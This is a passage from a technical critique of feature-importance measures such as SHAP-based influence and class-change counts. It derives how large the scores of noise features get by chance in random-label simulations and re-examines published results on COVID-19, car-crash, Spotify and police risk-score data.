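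Their description of the three-valued results is harder to accept. They call the influence of $X_3$ and $X_4$ "almost zero", which is fair compared with the 0.445 for $X_2=1$ but not with the −0.091 for $X_1=0$. A reader who didn't know how the labels were generated would have no basis for dismissing 0.042 while accepting −0.091.

The choice of classifier is another gap. The paper justifies scoring the training rows by calling the forest "an excellent classifier", since it was trained on those rows. With random labels the forest can't be excellent, because no classifier can predict new coin tosses better than chance. The paper leaves sensitivity to the classifier for future work, and the study of protein fragments suggests that this could matter a lot. The gene column that dominated several of González's models received at most 3.7% of the total score in any of the six tree-based ones, so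 testing only a random forest would not have revealed the problem.

These gaps matter for the paper's main application, to 10,454 COVID-19 patients in Galicia. Among patients with severe metabolic disease who went into intensive care, the six features have scores from 0.022 (urinary disease) to 0.098 (age), and the paper concludes that all six are influential. The lowest score is slightly below the 0.023 that $X_2$ received with random labels. This doesn't mean that the urinary disease score arose by chance, because the hospital data have ten times as many rows, spread over 432 possible combinations of feature values, and the simulation doesn't show how large a chance score would be in those data. Shuffling the intensive-care column, refitting the forest and recomputing the scores a few hundred times would measure that directly.

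### What a repeat should add

The random-label run took 12.4 minutes, so a hundred repeats at that speed would take about 21 hours. Nearly all of that time is avoidable, because rows with the same feature values and the same label have identical Shapley values, and four binary features allow only 16 combinations. After getting 16 outputs from each fitted forest, the experimenter needs only arithmetic to calculate the Shapley values.

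A repeat of the experiment should therefore be able to afford all of the following:

1. Several hundred label draws for each design, with a new forest for each draw, and a few extra forests fitted to the same labels to measure the forest's own randomness.
2. At least three sample sizes, for both the two-valued and the three-valued features.
3. Logistic regression and a plain lookup table alongside the forest. The lookup table's scores are easy to verify by hand, which makes it a good check on the code.
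4. A rare label as well as an even one, for instance with 5% of rows labelled 1.
5. Scores on the training rows and on a large set of new rows.

For each run, the experimenter should record the random seed, the number of rows behind every average, and the classifier's accuracy on new rows, which should be no better than chance when the label is random. The experimenter should also record the unrounded signed scores, with their mean and standard deviation over the repeats. The three-valued design should be run with random labels too. Davila-Pena and colleagues ran it only with informative features, so their tables can't show how much of $X_4$'s 0.042 comes from sparser data and how much from random variation in a single draw.

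## How sample size and feature value set the size of a chance score

The eight random-label scores published by Davila-Pena and colleagues come in pairs with opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, such as −0.019 and 0.023 for $X_2$. In each pair, the positive score is slightly larger in size. Both patterns, and the rough size of the scores, can be worked out from the design of the simulation. The paper doesn't include this calculation, so what follows is a reconstruction from the design, which had 1,000 rows, four fair binary features and a fair binary label.

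### A chance rate in every cell

Each of the 16 combinations of feature values is a cell with about 62 rows. Every label is a coin toss, so the share of label 1 in a cell is 0.5 plus a chance deviation, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25/62.5}=0.063$. If a random forest's trees keep splitting until they run out of features, the forest's output for each cell is close to that cell's share. Each tree computes the share from a random sample of the rows, but averaging over many trees removes most of the noise this sampling adds. The forest is therefore close to a lookup table like the one in the drug trial.

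Getting from outputs to scores takes one more result. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that when the features are independent, a Shapley value is the feature's main effect plus an equal share of every interaction the feature takes part in. With four features, the score of $X_1$ is

$$\phi_1=f_1+\tfrac12(f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{14})+\tfrac13(f_{123}+f_{124}+f_{134})+\tfrac14 f_{1234}$$

The main effect $f_1$ is how much the average output changes when only $X_1$ is known. The interaction $f_{12}$ is what knowing $X_1$ and $X_2$ together adds beyond their two main effects. Interactions among larger groups are defined the same way.

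Davila-Pena and colleagues give equal weight to both values of a missing feature, so the overall average lies exactly halfway between the average output at $X_1=0$ and the average output at $X_1=1$. The main effect is therefore $+d$ at one value and $-d$ at the other, where $d$ is half the gap. Each of the two averages rests on about 500 coin tosses and has a standard deviation of 0.022. The gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.032, and half the gap has

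$$\text{sd}(d)=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}=0.016\quad\text{at } n=1{,}000$$

If a share $p$ of the labels are 1, the 0.5 becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

Each interaction also has a standard deviation of 0.016, and adding up their shares brings the standard deviation of a single row's Shapley value to 0.023. But the published scores are averages over rows with the same value of $X_1$, which cover eight cells. Each interaction is positive in four of those cells and negative in the other four, so it nearly cancels in the average, leaving a score close to $+d$ or $-d$.

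### Why the scores lean upwards

The cancellation isn't complete, because the published scores cover only the training rows with label 1. For example, if two cells have 62 rows each, with 35 labelled 1 in the first and 27 in the second, the outputs are 0.565 and 0.435, which average 0.5. But the average over the rows with label 1 counts the first output 35 times and the second 27 times, which gives 0.508, an upward shift of 0.008.

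In general, the shift equals the average squared deviation of the cells divided by $p$. A cell's squared deviation averages $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of rows in the cell. Measuring the deviations from the cells' own average uses up one of them, which leaves

$$\text{average upward shift}=\frac{(\text{cells}-1)(1-p)}{n}=\frac{15\times0.5}{1{,}000}=0.0075$$

This is the shift in the total score of all four features, and a single feature's share of it averages about 0.002.

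The shift is closely related to impurity importance (MDI), which measures how much a feature's splits reduce the variation of the label within the nodes of a tree. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) discusses a simpler relative of SHAP that follows a row down a tree and credits each change in the average label to the feature at that split. Multiplying these credits by the labels and averaging over the training rows gives exactly the impurity importance. With labels of 0 and 1, this amounts to adding up the credits of the rows with label 1, the same rows that Davila-Pena and colleagues select. In the drug trial, the classifier lowered the squared error on the training patients from 0.25 to 0.245, a gain of 0.005. Dividing this gain by 0.5, the share of patients who got the drug, gives 0.010, the upward shift in that trial.

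A result in an appendix by Loecher gives a second way to derive the 0.0075. Splitting a node of $N$ rows on an uninformative feature appears to reduce the label's variance, $\sigma^2$, by $\sigma^2/N$ on average, because two averages always fit a sample at least as well as one. Loecher proves this for out-of-bag rows (those left out of a tree's training sample), but the algebra also holds for training rows if the tree didn't use their labels to choose the split. A node with $N$ of the $n$ rows counts for $N/n$ of the total, so each split contributes $\sigma^2/n$ regardless of node size. Making 16 cells takes 15 splits, so the total is 15 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.00375, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.0075 again. The order of the splits doesn't matter, because a fully grown tree always ends with the same 16 cells.

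### Checking the arithmetic against the published table

Half the gap between a feature's two published scores estimates $d$, and their midpoint estimates the upward shift. The midpoint of the two totals estimates the combined shift for all four features.

| Feature | Half the gap | Midpoint of its scores | Midpoint of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| $X_2$ | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
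| $X_3$ | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.0085 |
| $X_4$ | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Prediction | standard deviation 0.016 | 0.0014 | 0.0070 |

The predicted midpoints are slightly below the shifts derived above because a plain midpoint does not account for the higher-scoring value also having more rows with label 1. The published midpoints average 0.0015 for the single features and 0.008 for the totals. The total should vary between draws of labels with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the agreement is as close as could be expected. The agreement is stronger evidence because nothing in the calculation was fitted to the published scores.

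The half-gaps have a root mean square of 0.012, somewhat below the predicted 0.016, but four draws would give a value this low or lower about a third of the time. The largest half-gap, 0.021 for $X_2$, isn't surprising either, since at least one of the four features should have a half-gap that large more than half the time.

The same method works for the noise features in the two positive controls. In the binary one, half of the labels are certain, which lowers the standard deviation of $d$ from 0.016 to 0.011. The published half-gaps for $X_3$ and $X_4$ were 0.000 and 0.010. In the three-valued control, each value has only a third of the rows. The rows with label 1 are also concentrated in certain combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$, so interactions between those features and the noise features no longer cancel. The standard deviation of a noise score is about 0.018. The 0.042 that $X_4$ received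 at the value 0 is a little over two standard deviations from zero, so it looks like a somewhat unlucky draw from noisier scores rather than a sign of a fault in the measure.

### How the two parts shrink as the sample grows

For four fair binary features and a fair label, the two formulas give:

| Rows | Rows per cell | Standard deviation of a feature's score | Average upward shift, four features together |
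|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 0.016 | 0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 0.0050 | 0.00075 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 0.0016 | 0.000075 |

A hundredfold increase in rows divides the standard deviation by 10 and the shift by 100. The two are equal at 225 rows. With fewer rows, the shift from scoring the training rows is larger than a feature's typical chance effect. With a few thousand rows or more, the shift hardly matters. The figures for 100 rows are rough because cells of about six rows vary a lot in size.

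How quickly a noise feature's score shrinks as the sample grows helps identify the score's cause. If quadrupling the sample halves the score's typical size, the score looks like an ordinary chance effect. A fall to a quarter suggests that scoring the training rows produced most of it. A score that stays the same has another cause, either a real relationship or a flaw in the method.

When 5% of 1,000 rows have label 1, the standard deviation of a feature's score falls to 0.007 because the label varies less, but the total shift almost doubles, to 0.014. Analysts often score the rare outcome, such as death or fraud, because they want to explain it. In a small sample, they should expect all-positive totals even when the features are useless.

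The formula for the shift doesn't require cells of equal size, so it also gives a rough estimate for the COVID-19 data in the same paper. Those data cover 10,454 patients, with 432 possible combinations of feature values. If admission to intensive care had been random, the total score of the admitted patients would have been too high by at most about 0.04 on average. The published total for admitted patients with severe metabolic disease is 0.412, about ten times as large. But that group probably has fewer patients per combination than the full sample, which would make its shift larger than 0.04. The estimate also doesn't show how to divide the shift among six features.

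### Rare and extreme values

So far every value has been equally common, and a feature's two scores have had the same size. Most real features aren't like that. A linear model shows what changes, because its Shapley values have a simple form. If the features are independent and feature $j$ has the fitted coefficient $\beta_j$, its score for a row is

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, states this result. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it by showing that adding the feature changes the expected output by $\beta_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ whatever group it joins, so that averaging over the groups changes nothing.

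The true coefficient of a noise feature is zero. The fitted coefficient has a standard deviation of $\sigma/(s\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label's unexplained part and $s$ is that of the feature. For a row that lies $z$ standard deviations from the feature's average, the score therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,|z|$$

A row with the average feature value scores zero. With 1,000 rows and $\sigma=0.5$, a row one standard deviation from the average has a typical chance score of 0.016, and a row three standard deviations away has one of 0.047. If age were a noise feature in a medical model, the youngest and oldest patients would get its largest scores, and a plot of scores against age would show a straight line. The line would be an artefact of the model's form, and chance would determine its slope.

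A rare value of a binary feature is an extreme value in this sense. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 rows have the value 1 and 950 have the value 0. The feature's average is 0.05, so the value 1 is 0.95 from the average and the value 0 is 0.05 from it. The gap between the label rates of the two groups has a standard deviation of 0.073, nearly all of which comes from the small group. Multiplying the gap by these distances gives the scores.

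| What the method averages over | Value 1 (50 rows) | Value 0 (950 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| The rows in the data | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| Both values equally | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Both methods use the same fitted gap and differ only in the reference point they measure from. Averaging over the data puts that point near the common value, so the rare value's score is 19 times as large. Equal weights put it halfway between the two values, which adds noise from the rare value to the common value's score. A row with the value 0 then gets a typical chance score of 0.036, although the 950 coin-toss labels in its group are enough to estimate that group's label rate to within about 0.016.

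*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for features with any finite number of values. It builds every effect from fractions with a plus or minus sign in the numerator and the probability of the value in the denominator. For the feature above, dividing by 0.05 and by 0.95 gives the same ratio of 19 to 1. When all combinations of binary features are equally common, the fractions reduce to plain plus and minus signs, which is the mirrored pattern in the random-label table. Ferrere and colleagues note that real data rarely meet this condition.

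The choice of averaging also changes the global score. For the feature with 5% ones, the score would typically be about 0.0055 when the method averages over the data and 0.029 when it uses equal weights. A fair binary noise feature would get about 0.013 with either method. So, with the same labels and the same fitted model, the rare noise feature looks less important than the fair one when averaging over the data and more important with equal weights. The influence measure of Davila-Pena and colleagues uses equal weights, so it helps to check how many rows have the rarest value of each feature before comparing scores.

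### Why a mean of absolute scores stays above zero

A noise feature's signed scores cancel over many draws of the label, but their absolute values can't. Its global SHAP score averages those absolute values, so it stays above zero unless every local score is zero.

The size of this floor is easy to work out for one normally distributed noise feature in a linear model. The average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation. This factor comes in twice, once for the chance coefficient and once for the row's distance from the average:

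$$E\bigl[\text{mean }|\phi|\bigr]=\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\approx\frac{0.64\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

With $\sigma=1$, this floor is 0.064 at 100 rows, 0.020 at 1,000 and 0.0064 at 10,000. Repeating the simulation with fresh labels gives a better estimate of the floor, but only a larger sample lowers it. Squaring the scores before averaging doesn't remove the floor either, because the mean squared score of the same feature has expected value $\sigma^2/n$, which falls faster as $n$ grows but is still positive.

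Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, treat the same problem more generally by estimating the mean absolute SHAP score under the true relationship between features and label. The usual method computes this score from a fitted model, and they show that the model's errors carry over directly into the estimate. For the usual confidence interval to be valid, the model's error would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is generally impossible. They correct the estimate for these errors, but the correction needs a derivative, and the absolute value has no derivative at zero, where an irrelevant feature's scores should be. They replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which is also zero at zero, and let $\beta$ grow with the sample size so that the difference between the two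 functions vanishes.

Even then, the variance that the method uses for its confidence interval goes to zero for a completely irrelevant feature, and the normal approximation behind the interval fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a fixed minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary. I take this as a warning against checking whether an ordinary interval of plus or minus two standard errors around a global SHAP score includes zero, because that interval is least reliable for noise features.

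Some global scores can be negative, so their estimates for unused features can average close to zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) measures how much a feature reduces the squared error in predicting the model's output. The estimate can be negative even though the true value can't. In a simulation with 500 rows and two features that the prediction function didn't use, the estimates for those features averaged −0.009 and −0.008 over 100 repeats. The weakest features that the function did use had a true importance of 1.

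The method avoids squaring a noisy estimate, because the square of an estimate with random error is too large on average by the variance of that error. Gnasso divides the random draws behind each estimate into two independent halves, computes the error from each half and multiplies the two results. Because the random errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average. This is an improvement, but it solves a different problem from the one in the drug trial. The prediction function in this simulation was fixed in advance, so the only noise came from estimating its importance scores. When a model is fitted to random labels, the chance patterns are part of the function, and the method would correctly show that the model uses them.

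### What unseen rows change

Scoring new rows removes the upward shift, as in the drug trial. The total score of the new rows with label 1 averages zero over many draws.

The mean absolute score hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on the rows' labels. For the forest in the random-label simulation, one feature's mean absolute score would be about 0.018 on both the training rows and a million new ones.

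Loecher demonstrates this with data on the passengers of the Titanic, where the passenger's identification number has nothing to do with survival. Computing SHAP scores separately for the out-of-bag rows didn't remove that number's spurious importance. Multiplying each score by the row's label before averaging removed it for the out-of-bag rows. Those rows played no part in the fit, so a noise feature's scores for them are unrelated to the label, and the products average zero. However, the result no longer describes how strongly the model uses the feature.

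*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes another remedy, an existing correction that splits the sample and shrinks a feature's SHAP scores according to how well they agree with its out-of-sample scores. For example, if two models are fitted to separate halves of the data, a real effect has the same sign in both. The chance coefficients of a noise feature are independent, so they have opposite signs half the time, and the product of the two scores averages zero. Scoring new rows without fitting a second model doesn't have this effect, because the coefficient stays the same.

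### Where the approximations break

All of this assumes a classifier that fits each cell's label rate freely and has enough rows to do so. Ten binary features make 1,024 cells, so 1,000 rows give about one row per cell. The formula then puts the upward shift at 0.51, which is impossible because no output can be more than 0.5 above an average of 0.5. About 640 of the cells would contain any rows, and a lookup table that returned 0.5 for the empty ones would have a shift of about 0.32. A forest has to fill the empty cells from their neighbours, and its scores depend on how it does this. No simple formula covers that case, so the experimenter has to simulate it.

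Still, the shift grows as the cells get smaller, because the number of cells divided by $n$ is one over the number of rows per cell. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves a similar result for impurity importance in real trees, where an upper bound on the bias is inversely proportional to the minimum number of rows allowed in a leaf. In its simulations, the bias of SHAP also increased with tree depth.

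If the model can fit interactions, adding features raises the chance scores even when every cell is well filled. With 100,000 rows and four binary features, a lookup table gives a noise feature an average absolute score of about 0.0018. With ten features, the score is about 0.0061, because each feature is part of 511 interactions instead of seven, and each interaction has its own chance deviation. A linear model fits no interactions, so its score stays at about 0.0013 in both cases. With ten features, the choice of model alone can therefore change a noise feature's global score by a factor of almost five.

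Restricting the model also lowers the upward shift. A model with only the four main effects can fit four chance effects instead of 15, so its total shift at 1,000 rows is 0.002 instead of 0.0075. Regularisation, which penalises a model for departing from a constant prediction, lowers both the chance effects and the shift. If it pulls every cell halfway back to the overall rate, it halves both. A penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero gives most noise features a score of zero and leaves nonzero scores only for the few with the largest chance effects. The scores are then far from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the $0.5/\sqrt n$ rule does not describe either group.

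The way a forest combines its trees can affect chance scores more than any of these factors. In some programs, each tree votes for one label and the forest's output is the share of votes. A cell in which 52% of the rows have label 1 may then get an output well above 0.52, because label 1 has a small majority in most trees and each of those trees votes for it. With random labels, the vote shares spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, however many rows there are. For four binary features, this gives $d$ a standard deviation of about 0.07 at any sample size. The published half-gaps of 0.004 to 0.021 are much too small for that, so the forest of Davila-Pena and colleagues almost certainly averaged its trees' probabilities.

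## Measures that keep noise features above zero at any sample size

A forest that classifies by majority vote discards the margin of each vote, so the scores that noise features get by chance don't shrink as the sample grows. Some influence measures create the same problem with any classifier because they use only each row's predicted class and ignore its predicted probability.

### Counting changes of class

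Datta and colleagues measure a feature's influence by counting how often a change in that feature changes the assigned class. Their dataset $B$ is a set of feature combinations, and the classifier $v$ assigns each one to class 0 or 1. The count for feature $i$ is

$$\chi_i=\sum_{a\in B}\;\sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},b)\in B}\bigl|v(a_{-i},b)-v(a)\bigr|$$

where $(a_{-i},b)$ is the combination $a$ with the value of feature $i$ replaced by $b$. Dividing by the number of combinations gives the average number of changes per combination. With four binary features and all 16 combinations present, each feature has eight pairs of cells that differ only in that feature. Its score is then the share of those pairs in which the two cells have different classes.

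Three axioms determine this count up to a constant factor. The dummy axiom is the dummy property from the first section, applied to a dataset. Symmetry requires that renaming the features, or the values of a feature, leaves the scores unchanged. The disjoint union axiom requires that if the combinations in one class stay fixed and those in the other are split into two separate batches, the scores from the two batches add up to the score for the combined data.

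Shapley's rule is usually derived from a different axiom, additivity, which requires that the score for the sum of two classifiers equal the sum of their scores. Datta and colleagues had to drop it because, together with symmetry and the dummy axiom, it forces every score to zero. For example, the drug trial's two features give four kinds of patient, and so four classifiers that each return 1 for just one kind. Renaming values turns any of these classifiers into any other, so smoking must get the same score, $s$, in all four. The sum of the classifier for smokers over 65 and the one for non-smokers over 65 returns 1 for everyone over 65 and ignores smoking, so smoking should score zero, but additivity gives it $2s$. Therefore $s=0$, and since every classifier is a sum of some of these four, smoking always scores zero.

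This result does not apply to the Shapley-based scores of Davila-Pena and colleagues because they are assigned to each value of a feature separately. Being a smoker can score $+s$ and being a non-smoker $-s$, and the two cancel. A single score for the whole feature that treats its values as interchangeable cannot cancel this way, because swapping the values does not change its sign.

### Why four noise features scored 0.375

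Davila-Pena and colleagues applied the count to the forest from their random-label simulation, and all four features scored 0.375. They didn't explain the number, and the following derivation is not in their paper.

Suppose the classifier gives each cell the label that most of its training rows have, as a fully grown forest nearly does. When the true label rate is one half, either label is equally likely to be the majority in a cell. More rows bring the cell's label rate closer to 0.5 but don't change those odds. Two neighbouring cells therefore disagree half the time, and the expected score of a noise feature is 0.5 at every sample size. With eight pairs the standard deviation is 0.18, so a score of 0.375 (three pairs out of eight) is an ordinary result.

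A feature scores zero only if all eight of its pairs agree, which happens once in 256 draws. In half of all draws, an odd number of the 16 cells has class 1, and then none of the four features can score zero. This is because a pair that agrees contains either no cells of class 1 or two, so an odd total means every feature has at least one pair that disagrees.

Using more binary features makes a noise feature's score more stable, but around 0.5 rather than zero. With ten binary features and every cell filled, each feature has 512 pairs, and nearly all noise features would score between 0.45 and 0.55. Noise features with more values score higher. The expected score for a noise feature with $m$ values is $(m-1)/2$, because each row has $m-1$ alternatives to compare with, so a feature with ten values has an expected score of 4.5.

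The result depends heavily on the label rate. If 60% of labels are 1, a cell with 62 rows has about a 5% chance of a majority of zeros, so neighbouring cells disagree about 10% of the time. With ten times as many rows, such a majority almost never occurs. For four binary noise features, the expected scores are:

| Rows | Label rate 0.50 | Label rate 0.51 | Label rate 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
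| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

An experimenter who chose a label rate of 0.6 and 10,000 rows would conclude that the count handles noise perfectly. The effect depends on the label rate within a cell, not the overall rate, which is rarely exactly one half in real data. Any group of cases that the features can't separate has the same effect if its label rate is near one half.

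### The same count beside informative features

In the first positive control, the label copies $X_1$ in half of the rows and $X_2$ in the other half. The count gave scores of 0.50 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0.25 for each of the two noise features. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree, the label is certain. When they differ, as they do in eight of the 16 cells, the label rate is one half and either class is equally likely. Of the eight pairs of cells that differ only in a given noise feature, four therefore always have matching classes and four have different classes half the time. This gives an expected score of 0.25, which matches the published score.

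The expected score for $X_1$ is 0.5. But a noise feature has the same expected score when all the labels are random, so an analyst can't tell from a score of 0.5 alone which kind of feature produced it.

The equal scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ were also somewhat lucky. The class of each of the eight disputed cells matches either $X_1$ or $X_2$, and the score of $X_1$ is the share that match $X_1$. The two scores add up to 1, but they are equal in only 27% of draws. In about one draw in seven, $X_1$ would score 0.25 or less, no better than a typical noise feature. Collecting more rows would not change these probabilities.

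In the three-valued control, the label copies $X_1$ in a third of the rows and $X_2$ in the rest. With enough data, a cell's most common label is always the value of $X_2$. At 1,000 rows, with about 12 rows per cell, the value of $X_1$ wins by chance in roughly 12% of the cells where the two differ. Those accidents account for the published scores:

| Feature | Expected at 1,000 rows | Published | With unlimited rows |
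|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.31 | 0.321 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 1.83 | 1.827 | 2 |
| $X_3$ | 0.28 | 0.296 | 0 |
| $X_4$ | 0.28 | 0.296 | 0 |

Davila-Pena and colleagues object that the count doesn't show how much more influential $X_1$ is than the noise features. The calculation suggests a worse problem, which is that with more data $X_1$ would score zero along with the noise, even though it determines a third of the labels. It scores above zero only because some cells get the wrong class.

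### Absolute values and hard classes

Unlike a Shapley score, the count takes absolute values, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel, and it uses assigned classes instead of probabilities.

The signed counterpart is the Banzhaf value. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of what a player adds to all groups of the other players, with equal weight on each group. It was first used for voting, where a new supporter can turn a losing group into a winning one but never the reverse, so all the changes have the same direction and taking absolute values makes no difference. With a classifier fitted to random labels, the changes go in both directions.

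Separating the two choices shows what each contributes. For four binary noise features and a fair random label, the scores are:

| Type of score | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Classes, absolute changes | average 0.50 | average 0.50 |
| Classes, signed changes | average 0, standard deviation 0.25 | average 0, standard deviation 0.25 |
| Probabilities, absolute changes | average 0.071 | average 0.023 |
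| Probabilities, signed changes | average 0, standard deviation 0.032 | average 0, standard deviation 0.010 |

Taking absolute values makes the average score positive, but the scores don't shrink as the sample grows because they measure changes of class. If those changes were signed, the scores would average zero over many simulations, but an analyst with one dataset would still see scores of around 0.25 or −0.25.

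Datta and colleagues extend the count to any measure of distance between two outcomes, which makes a repair possible. The difference between two predicted probabilities is one such distance. When the count uses this distance, noise features still score above zero, but their scores fall as the sample grows.

### Scoring labelled rows without a classifier

Another approach leaves out the classifier altogether. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, score a single row by comparing it with all the other labelled rows. For row $x$, feature $i$ gets

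$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}(y_i-x_i)\,\alpha(\lVert y-x\rVert)\,s(x,y)$$

where $s(x,y)$ is 1 if the two rows have the same label and −1 if they don't. The weight $\alpha$ can be any non-negative function of the distance between the rows. A positive score is supposed to mean that increasing the feature makes the row's label more likely. They call these monotone influence measures, because adding a row with a higher feature value and the same label can never lower the score.

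Sliwinski and colleagues' non-bias axiom requires every feature's expected score to be zero if the labels of all the other rows are fair coin tosses. They call this requirement "absolutely necessary". Their formula meets it because $s$ is then equally likely to be 1 or −1, but the count of class changes does not.

But the axiom covers only fair coins. Suppose that a share $p$ of the labels match the label of row $x$, still independently of the features. The average of $s$ is then $2p-1$. If all rows have equal weight and the weights add up to 1, the expected score is

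$$E[\phi_i(x)]=(2p-1)\,(\bar x_i-x_i)$$

This is zero only if the labels are balanced or the row has the average feature value. For example, if 90% of patients survive and age is unrelated to survival, a survivor whose age is two standard deviations above average gets an expected score of −1.6 standard deviations. A survivor equally far below average gets +1.6. With 1,000 patients, random variation around these values is about 0.04. Adding patients reduces this variation but not the expected scores. The older survivor's score is nonzero because most patients are younger than that survivor and most patients survived, so most survivors are younger too.

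The two scores also contradict each other, since the first would mean that survival becomes less likely with age and the second that it becomes more likely. Changing the weights changes the size of the effect, but it doesn't change the score's sign when the noise feature has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

This effect couldn't have appeared in the main experiment of Sliwinski and colleagues, because it used equal numbers of happy and sad faces (12,156 photographs in total). It may appear in their second experiment, which used risk scores from 0 to 500 that the Chicago police computed for people with arrest records. For numerical labels, $s(x,y)$ in the formula becomes the difference between the two labels, $c(y)-c(x)$, so a noise feature has an expected score of $(\bar c-c(x))(\bar x_i-x_i)$ under equal weights. This is positive whenever the person is above average on both the risk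 score and the feature.

The police algorithm did not use race, but race got attribution scores of 38.55 and 25.05 in the two published examples. Sliwinski and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between race and the features the algorithm did use. That may be part of the explanation, but they also coded race as 1 for everyone of the same race as the person being scored and 0 for everyone else, so the person being scored always has the highest possible value. Anyone with an above-average risk score would then tend to get a positive attribution score for race, even if race were unrelated to risk. The two people had risk scores of 346 and 448, which are probably above average. Narcotics arrests got an attribution score of +22.12 for the person who had one and −7.64 for the person who had none. The formula would give the same change of sign for a feature with no effect.

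Subtracting the average label before comparing rows would remove the effect, but it would violate one of the six axioms, since Sliwinski and colleagues prove that only their formula satisfies them all. That axiom would be monotonicity, because each added row also changes the average. An analyst who wants to keep the formula can instead draw a sample with equal numbers of each label.

### When the classifier is the subject

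A defender of the count can argue that 0.375 is correct, because changing the feature in that forest does change the class for six of the 16 combinations. Davila-Pena and colleagues themselves point out that Datta and colleagues study a fixed classifier. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes requiring that a score be nonzero exactly when the feature is relevant to the explanation of the prediction. Under that requirement, zero would be the wrong score for a noise feature that the forest relies on.

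This reply works when people have to live with the classifier's decisions. Chen and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is refused a bank loan and wants to know what to change. Even if the bank had trained its model on coin tosses, the applicant would still be refused, and a feature that reverses the decision would still matter. Hard classes are appropriate here too, because the bank either grants the loan or doesn't. Datta and colleagues had this kind of use in mind. They simulated 1,200 browsers with different ages, genders and languages to study which advertisements Google displayed. The score for language averaged 0.033 across 55 advertisements but was 0.167 for one in Spanish, which only browsers set to Spanish received.

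The reply fails when the classifier is only a means of learning about something else. Chen and colleagues contrast the bank with a search for genes that affect a patient's response to a cancer drug, where the particular model doesn't matter. The COVID-19 study is like the gene search, since its purpose was to find out which patients get worse. The reply can't defend monotone influence measures, because they are computed without querying a classifier. *ExplainerPFN (2026)*, which presents a later method that also works without access to the model, describes such explanations as true to the data "by necessity".

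### When every feature scores zero

Using predicted classes instead of probabilities can also hide real effects. In the 2024 car-crash study, Davila-Pena and colleagues applied this count to three classifiers. The support vector machine predicted survival for everyone, so no change in any feature could change the class, and every feature scored zero. Speed and seat belts affect who dies in a crash, but even a feature that raised the risk of death from 2% to 20% would score zero, because both figures are below one half.

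The other two classifiers only partly avoided the problem. The random forest predicted 69 deaths and logistic regression predicted 101, but there were actually 777, so their scores depend on the few combinations of features for which predicted risk exceeded one half. The forest ranked high speed first, with 0.43, and a frontal collision second, with 0.12. Logistic regression reversed the order, with 0.35 for a frontal collision and 0.20 for speed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation (2026)* reports that different types of model can disagree about features even when their predictions are equivalent. Here the predictions also differed, so the reversal could be due to either the type of model or the difference in predictions.

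The same thing happened with data on the musical tastes of 1,226 Spotify users. Davila-Pena and colleagues used an extension of the count that allows for groups of related features, and tried to explain who listens to each of the 15 most popular artists. Only 16% of users listened to even the most popular artist, and every score from the support vector machine was zero.

In the crash data, the support vector machine's zeros mostly disappeared on the balanced sample, which suggests that the rarity of deaths had caused them. But a random label would have a rate of one half in the balanced sample, so chance would again decide each cell's class. Keeping all the rows and lowering the cut-off from one half to the overall death rate has the same effect, because a random label's rate in each cell would fall above or below that cut-off by chance. The nonzero scores from the balanced sample therefore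 need to be compared with scores from shuffled labels before they count as evidence of influence.

The feature recording whether the person was the driver or a passenger scored exactly zero with all three classifiers, in both the full data and the balanced sample. Davila-Pena and colleagues conclude that this feature has no influence. The zero in the balanced sample is suspicious, however, because a forest should change its prediction there for at least a few combinations even when a feature is pure noise. A column that had accidentally become constant during data preparation would produce exact zeros everywhere, so that would be worth checking first.

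Comparing predicted probabilities avoids both failures. A rise in risk from 2% to 20% adds 0.18 to the count, and the contribution of chance shrinks as each cell gets more samples. A support vector machine needs an extra calibration step to produce probabilities, but this is a minor drawback compared with getting a table of zeros.

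## Random forests: features with many values, and scoring on unseen data

Comparing predicted probabilities keeps chance scores small only if each combination of feature values gains rows as the sample grows. A feature with a different value in every row, such as a patient number, prevents this because each new row adds a new combination. Random forests are especially prone to the problem because their trees search for the splits that best fit the training labels, and a feature with many distinct values provides more splits that could fit them by chance.

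### How a tree chooses a split

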